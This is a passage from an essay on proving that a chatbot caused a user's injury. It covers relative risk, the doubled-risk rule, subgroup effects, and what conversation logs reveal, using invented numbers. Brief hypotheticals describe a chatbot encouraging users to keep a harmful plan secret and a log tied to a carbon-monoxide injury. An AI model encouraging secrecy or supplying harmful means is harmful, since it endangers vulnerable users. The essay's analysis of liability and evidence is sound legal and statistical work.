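These limits support the doubled-risk rule in only one direction. If the relative risk is above 2 and free of confounding, the probability of causation averages more than 50% among the people harmed, whether or not the chatbot protects others. But a relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%. A court that dismisses a claim because the relative risk is 1.11 is treating the lowest possible probability, 10%, as the actual one. The claimant still has the burden of proof, and a range of 10% to 100% doesn't meet it without other evidence.

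### When the net effect is zero

A chatbot can add no marginal harm overall and still harm hundreds of people. Suppose 1,200 of the million users come to harm with the chatbot and 1,200 would have come to harm with their substitutes, but the two groups are not identical.

| Invented numbers | Harmed with the substitute | Unharmed with the substitute | Total |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Harmed with the chatbot | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
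| Unharmed with the chatbot | 300 | 998,500 | 998,800 |
| Total | 1,200 | 998,800 | 1,000,000 |

A trial can measure only the totals, so it would find a relative risk of 1 and an excess fraction of zero, just as it would if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. Yet the chatbot harmed 300 people and protected 300 others, and the probability of causation for a randomly chosen case is 25%. One of the conditions Green and colleagues list for using the doubled-risk rule is that the exposure must not protect any part of the population studied.

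Researchers can detect the opposing effects if they can tell in advance who is likely to be harmed. Suppose the 300 people harmed all belong to a group of 100,000 users with a history of psychosis, who have 420 cases with the chatbot and would have had 120 with their substitutes. Everyone else has 780 cases and would have had 1,080. The relative risk in the vulnerable group is 3.5, so the probability of causation is at least 71%. A claimant from that group would pass the doubled-risk test, even though the chatbot's overall relative risk is 1. If no recorded trait separates the two groups, researchers can't detect the 300 injuries with a trial of any size.

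### What evidence about one person can add

When the mechanism is well understood and the injury follows quickly, a court can often trace the cause directly, without statistics. Tom's chatbot log, the altered heater and the carbon monoxide in his blood would establish how he was injured, but not whether the forum would have led to the same injury.

For illnesses with many possible causes, experts try to rule out the alternatives. Green and colleagues give the example of a disease in which genes account for half of the cases that occur without the exposure. If tests rule out the genetic cause in one patient, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough to make the exposure the more likely cause. This method helps much less when the relative risk is 1.11. The chatbot adds 1.2 cases per 10,000 to a background of 10.8. Ruling out half of the background raises the chance that the chatbot caused a given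 case from 10% to only 18% (1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 5.4)). To pass 50%, an expert would have to rule out almost nine-tenths of the background. The American Law Institute's draft adds that the method is of little help when most causes of a disease are unknown.

Applying a population figure to one case also assumes that the causes work separately. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but both together multiply it by 50 or 60, so neither figure alone gives the right probability for a smoker who worked with asbestos. Chatbots may well work similarly, doing most of their damage to people who were already depressed or delusional. If so, a company that points to a user's long history of depression has identified another possible cause, but also a reason the chatbot was more dangerous for him.

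Such people may not show up in an average. Green and colleagues quote an example in which an overall relative risk of 1.5 combines a relative risk of 5 in a tenth of the population with one of 1.1 in the rest. The attributable fraction is 80% for the first group and 9% for the second. Medical records showing which group a claimant belongs to could matter more than any improvement in the overall estimate.

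A full conversation log can show what the chatbot wrote, how often the person used it and which ideas came from each. Together with a timeline, it can rule out some explanations. If a man described his delusion in messages to his sister a month before he first used the chatbot, the chatbot didn't start it, though it may have made it worse. If his symptoms faded whenever he stopped using the chatbot and returned whenever he resumed, that would be fairly strong evidence that it contributed, but a suicide can't show such a pattern because it happens only once.

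A person's earlier searches are more direct evidence of what they would have done without the chatbot. Someone who had already found the same instructions on a website probably didn't need the chatbot for them. Someone who had never looked for help anywhere may have done nothing without it, and in the invented example this raises the lowest possible probability from 10% to 50%. Habits are an imperfect guide, because a person who searched last year might have phoned a friend this time.

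A striking passage in a log is hard to weigh as evidence that the chatbot caused a case. Suppose the chatbot encouraged the user to keep a plan secret in 60% of the cases it caused and 10% of the others. If it caused 120 of the 1,200 cases, such encouragement would appear in 72 of those and 108 of the rest, so finding it would raise the probability that the chatbot caused the case from 10% to 72 ÷ 180, or 40%. But nobody can directly measure how often it appears in each group without already knowing which cases the chatbot caused. Researchers could estimate the risk associated with such passages by comparing logs from users who came to harm with logs from similar users who didn't, though people already in danger may also be more likely to prompt them. Even a complete log records only what happened with the chatbot, so researchers would have to use evidence about other people and the person's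 own past to infer what he would have done that night without it.
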